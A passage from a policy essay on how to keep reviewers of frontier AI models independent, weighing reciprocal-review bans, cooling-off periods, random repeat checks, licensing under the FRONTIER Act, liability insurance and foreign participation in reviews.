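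A ban on reciprocal reviews, like the one US accountants had, would exclude few AI evaluators because most don't build frontier models. It would rule out exchanges like the one between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, which produced useful criticism, so regulators might allow these in addition to an independent review but not instead of one. A ban would be less effective if the three companies behind the Standards Authority ever started reviewing one another, because each could review the next in a circle, as the accountants' rule allowed.

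Waiting periods address career ties, but broader rules exclude more reviewers. Suppose an evaluator has 25 technical staff, about as many as METR has, and ten of them worked for AI developers within the past two years, two at each of five companies. If the rule bars all ten from any review, 15 people remain. If it bars them only from reviewing their former employer, 23 remain for each review. The narrower rule excludes far fewer people, but it doesn't affect a reviewer who hopes to work for a developer other than their former employer.

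It is harder to stop reviewers from taking a job with a developer they have just examined. Researchers might refuse to become reviewers if doing so closed off the best-paid jobs in their field for two years. A review body could pay departing staff during the wait, but some of their knowledge would be out of date by the end. A wait of a few months would deter fewer people, but it would also do less to discourage reviewers from trying to impress a future employer.

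To catch blind spots that reviewers from the industry share, review teams need people who did not learn what is normal at an AI developer or evaluator. Not all of these outsiders need to understand how a model works. A survey statistician could have judged whether Anthropic's follow-up questions put pressure on the employees it had surveyed, and an aviation safety inspector could ask whether engineers feel free to report mistakes. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several organisations could work together, and the FRONTIER Act would let verifiers subcontract specialist work. However, outsiders would miss many technical faults, and each additional person might leak a secret. Adding them to an expert team would be sensible, but using them in place of the experts would be risky.

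Repeat checks can help whatever the reviewer's motive, provided the second team doesn't share it. In the earlier model, suppose that a second team checks a share c of reports and always finds a hidden weakness, and that the reviewer loses F when this happens. He now reports the weakness if

B + c × F > S + p × L.

With the values used before (B = 4, S = 2 and L = 10) and p close to one, as it is for AI evaluators, F has to be more than 40 if c is 20%. That is four times the loss from offending one developer. An evaluator with five equally important clients would lose 50 if it lost its licence, which is enough to make it speak, but one with only two clients would lose 20, which is not enough. A light penalty might therefore not work when each client matters so much.

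If six developers each had two reports a year, checking a fifth of the reports would take two or three repeat reviews annually. The second team should come from a different organization and would need the same access to secrets as the first. It would also have to examine the model soon after the first review, before the developer changed it. CAISI could do the repeats while private evaluators did the main reviews, which would make good use of a small government staff.

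The FRONTIER Act would let the government order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings, but it would not require random checks. An official who trusted the verifiers might never order a reassessment. The government might also hesitate to punish a lenient verifier. If there were only four verifiers, revoking one licence would remove a quarter of the country's assessors and leave several developers looking for a replacement. Licensing a few more organisations than the developers need would make the threat of revocation more credible, though it might mean accepting weaker ones.

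If only one of these remedies were affordable, I would choose random repeat checks for AI, based on the evidence so far. They target both hidden findings and careless work, and they produce the comparison that outsiders have lacked in nuclear power.

### Should the industry run its own reviews?

Supporters of private oversight argue that developers and specialist verifiers understand the technology better than legislators do. As AI Frontiers summarises the case, rules written in advance soon go out of date, while private verifiers can keep improving their methods and compete to set better standards. A practical argument for the Standards Authority is that, if Congress does nothing, the alternative to an imperfect industry body may be no common standard. 李 reports that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

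AI Frontiers objects that verifiers will compete for the developers who pay them, which could reward leniency over rigour. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports licensed verifiers because other high-stakes industries don't leave such decisions entirely to the company concerned. Boeing, for example, would not decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem could fly. Both articles reject self-assessment, but they disagree about whether a licence is enough to make a verifier independent when the developer still chooses it.

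Supporters can reply that a verifier needs its licence more than it needs any one client. This is a good reply if the licensing agency can recognise a lenient report, which again requires a second examination. The agency's independence also matters, because an administration that wants companies to police themselves might not look hard for reasons to withdraw a licence. It would therefore help if the law required random checks and the publication of their results, instead of leaving both to an official's discretion.

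Mandatory liability insurance, which AI Frontiers prefers, would give the reviewer a financial stake in being right, because an insurer that overlooked a serious weakness might have to pay for the resulting harm. The Institute for Law and AI compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner may not care that a fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours, but an insurer covering the whole street does. The nuclear utilities' insurer similarly used INPO's grades to set premiums.

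The main weakness of insurance is that frontier AI could cause harm far beyond what an insurer can pay. An insurer with $5 billion in capital would have little financial reason to distinguish a $10 billion disaster from a $100 billion one, because either would ruin it. Brundage and colleagues also note that some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether, since the risks are new and hard to estimate. Insurance therefore seems better suited to moderate accidents than to the catastrophes that worry METR.

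Oxford Law Blogs (2025) published an argument that making developers share liability for one another's disasters would give them a reason to monitor one another and perhaps form a mutual insurer, as many large US law firms have done. The law would then make developers share the consequences of one another's accidents, as nuclear operators already do, which might reduce the free-rider problem. After an accident, however, the developers would share an interest in denying that any of them was to blame. Someone outside the group would therefore need to read their reviews before an accident, when candour could still save them money.

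### Could a rival government rely on these reviews?

An honest report for American directors might not persuade the Chinese government. Under the FRONTIER Act, US officials could see everything, while foreign governments would get the public version, redacted for reasons including trade secrets and national security. The US government would also have licensed the verifier. A Chinese official would reasonably wonder whether the redacted passages made the developer look worse.

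Removing collegial capture would not make a verifier's reassurances reliable, because a developer could still deceive a verifier that had no ties to it. Critical reports would be more persuasive abroad than reassuring ones, since an American verifier has little reason to invent an American developer's failings. So a rival government could learn something about known weaknesses from these reports, but it should put little weight on a statement that there are no others.

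Foreign members could make a review team more candid. A British or Indian expert is less likely to have worked with the developer's managers, and a Chinese expert would have little reason to protect them. But someone from a rival country might exaggerate faults or pass on secrets. Anthropic already redacts information from METR's assessments to avoid speeding up its competitors, so it is unlikely to show the same evidence to a rival government's representative. Experts from a country without a frontier developer would be easier to admit, though there are fewer of them and their governments may have close ties to the United States or China.

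Twenty-one countries and the EU called on September 22 for international oversight of frontier AI, according to Stan. If governments set up joint review teams, each member should be able to publish a dissent. Otherwise the team might have to agree on every word, as members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety had to in what they said about Zaporizhzhia.

A foreign government could also take part without seeing the most sensitive evidence. Its representative could randomly choose tests for a second team to repeat and watch that team run them, while the developer kept the model and the details of its training private. This would make it harder for a developer and a friendly evaluator to stage a good result, but it would not reveal a dangerous model that the developer had never mentioned.
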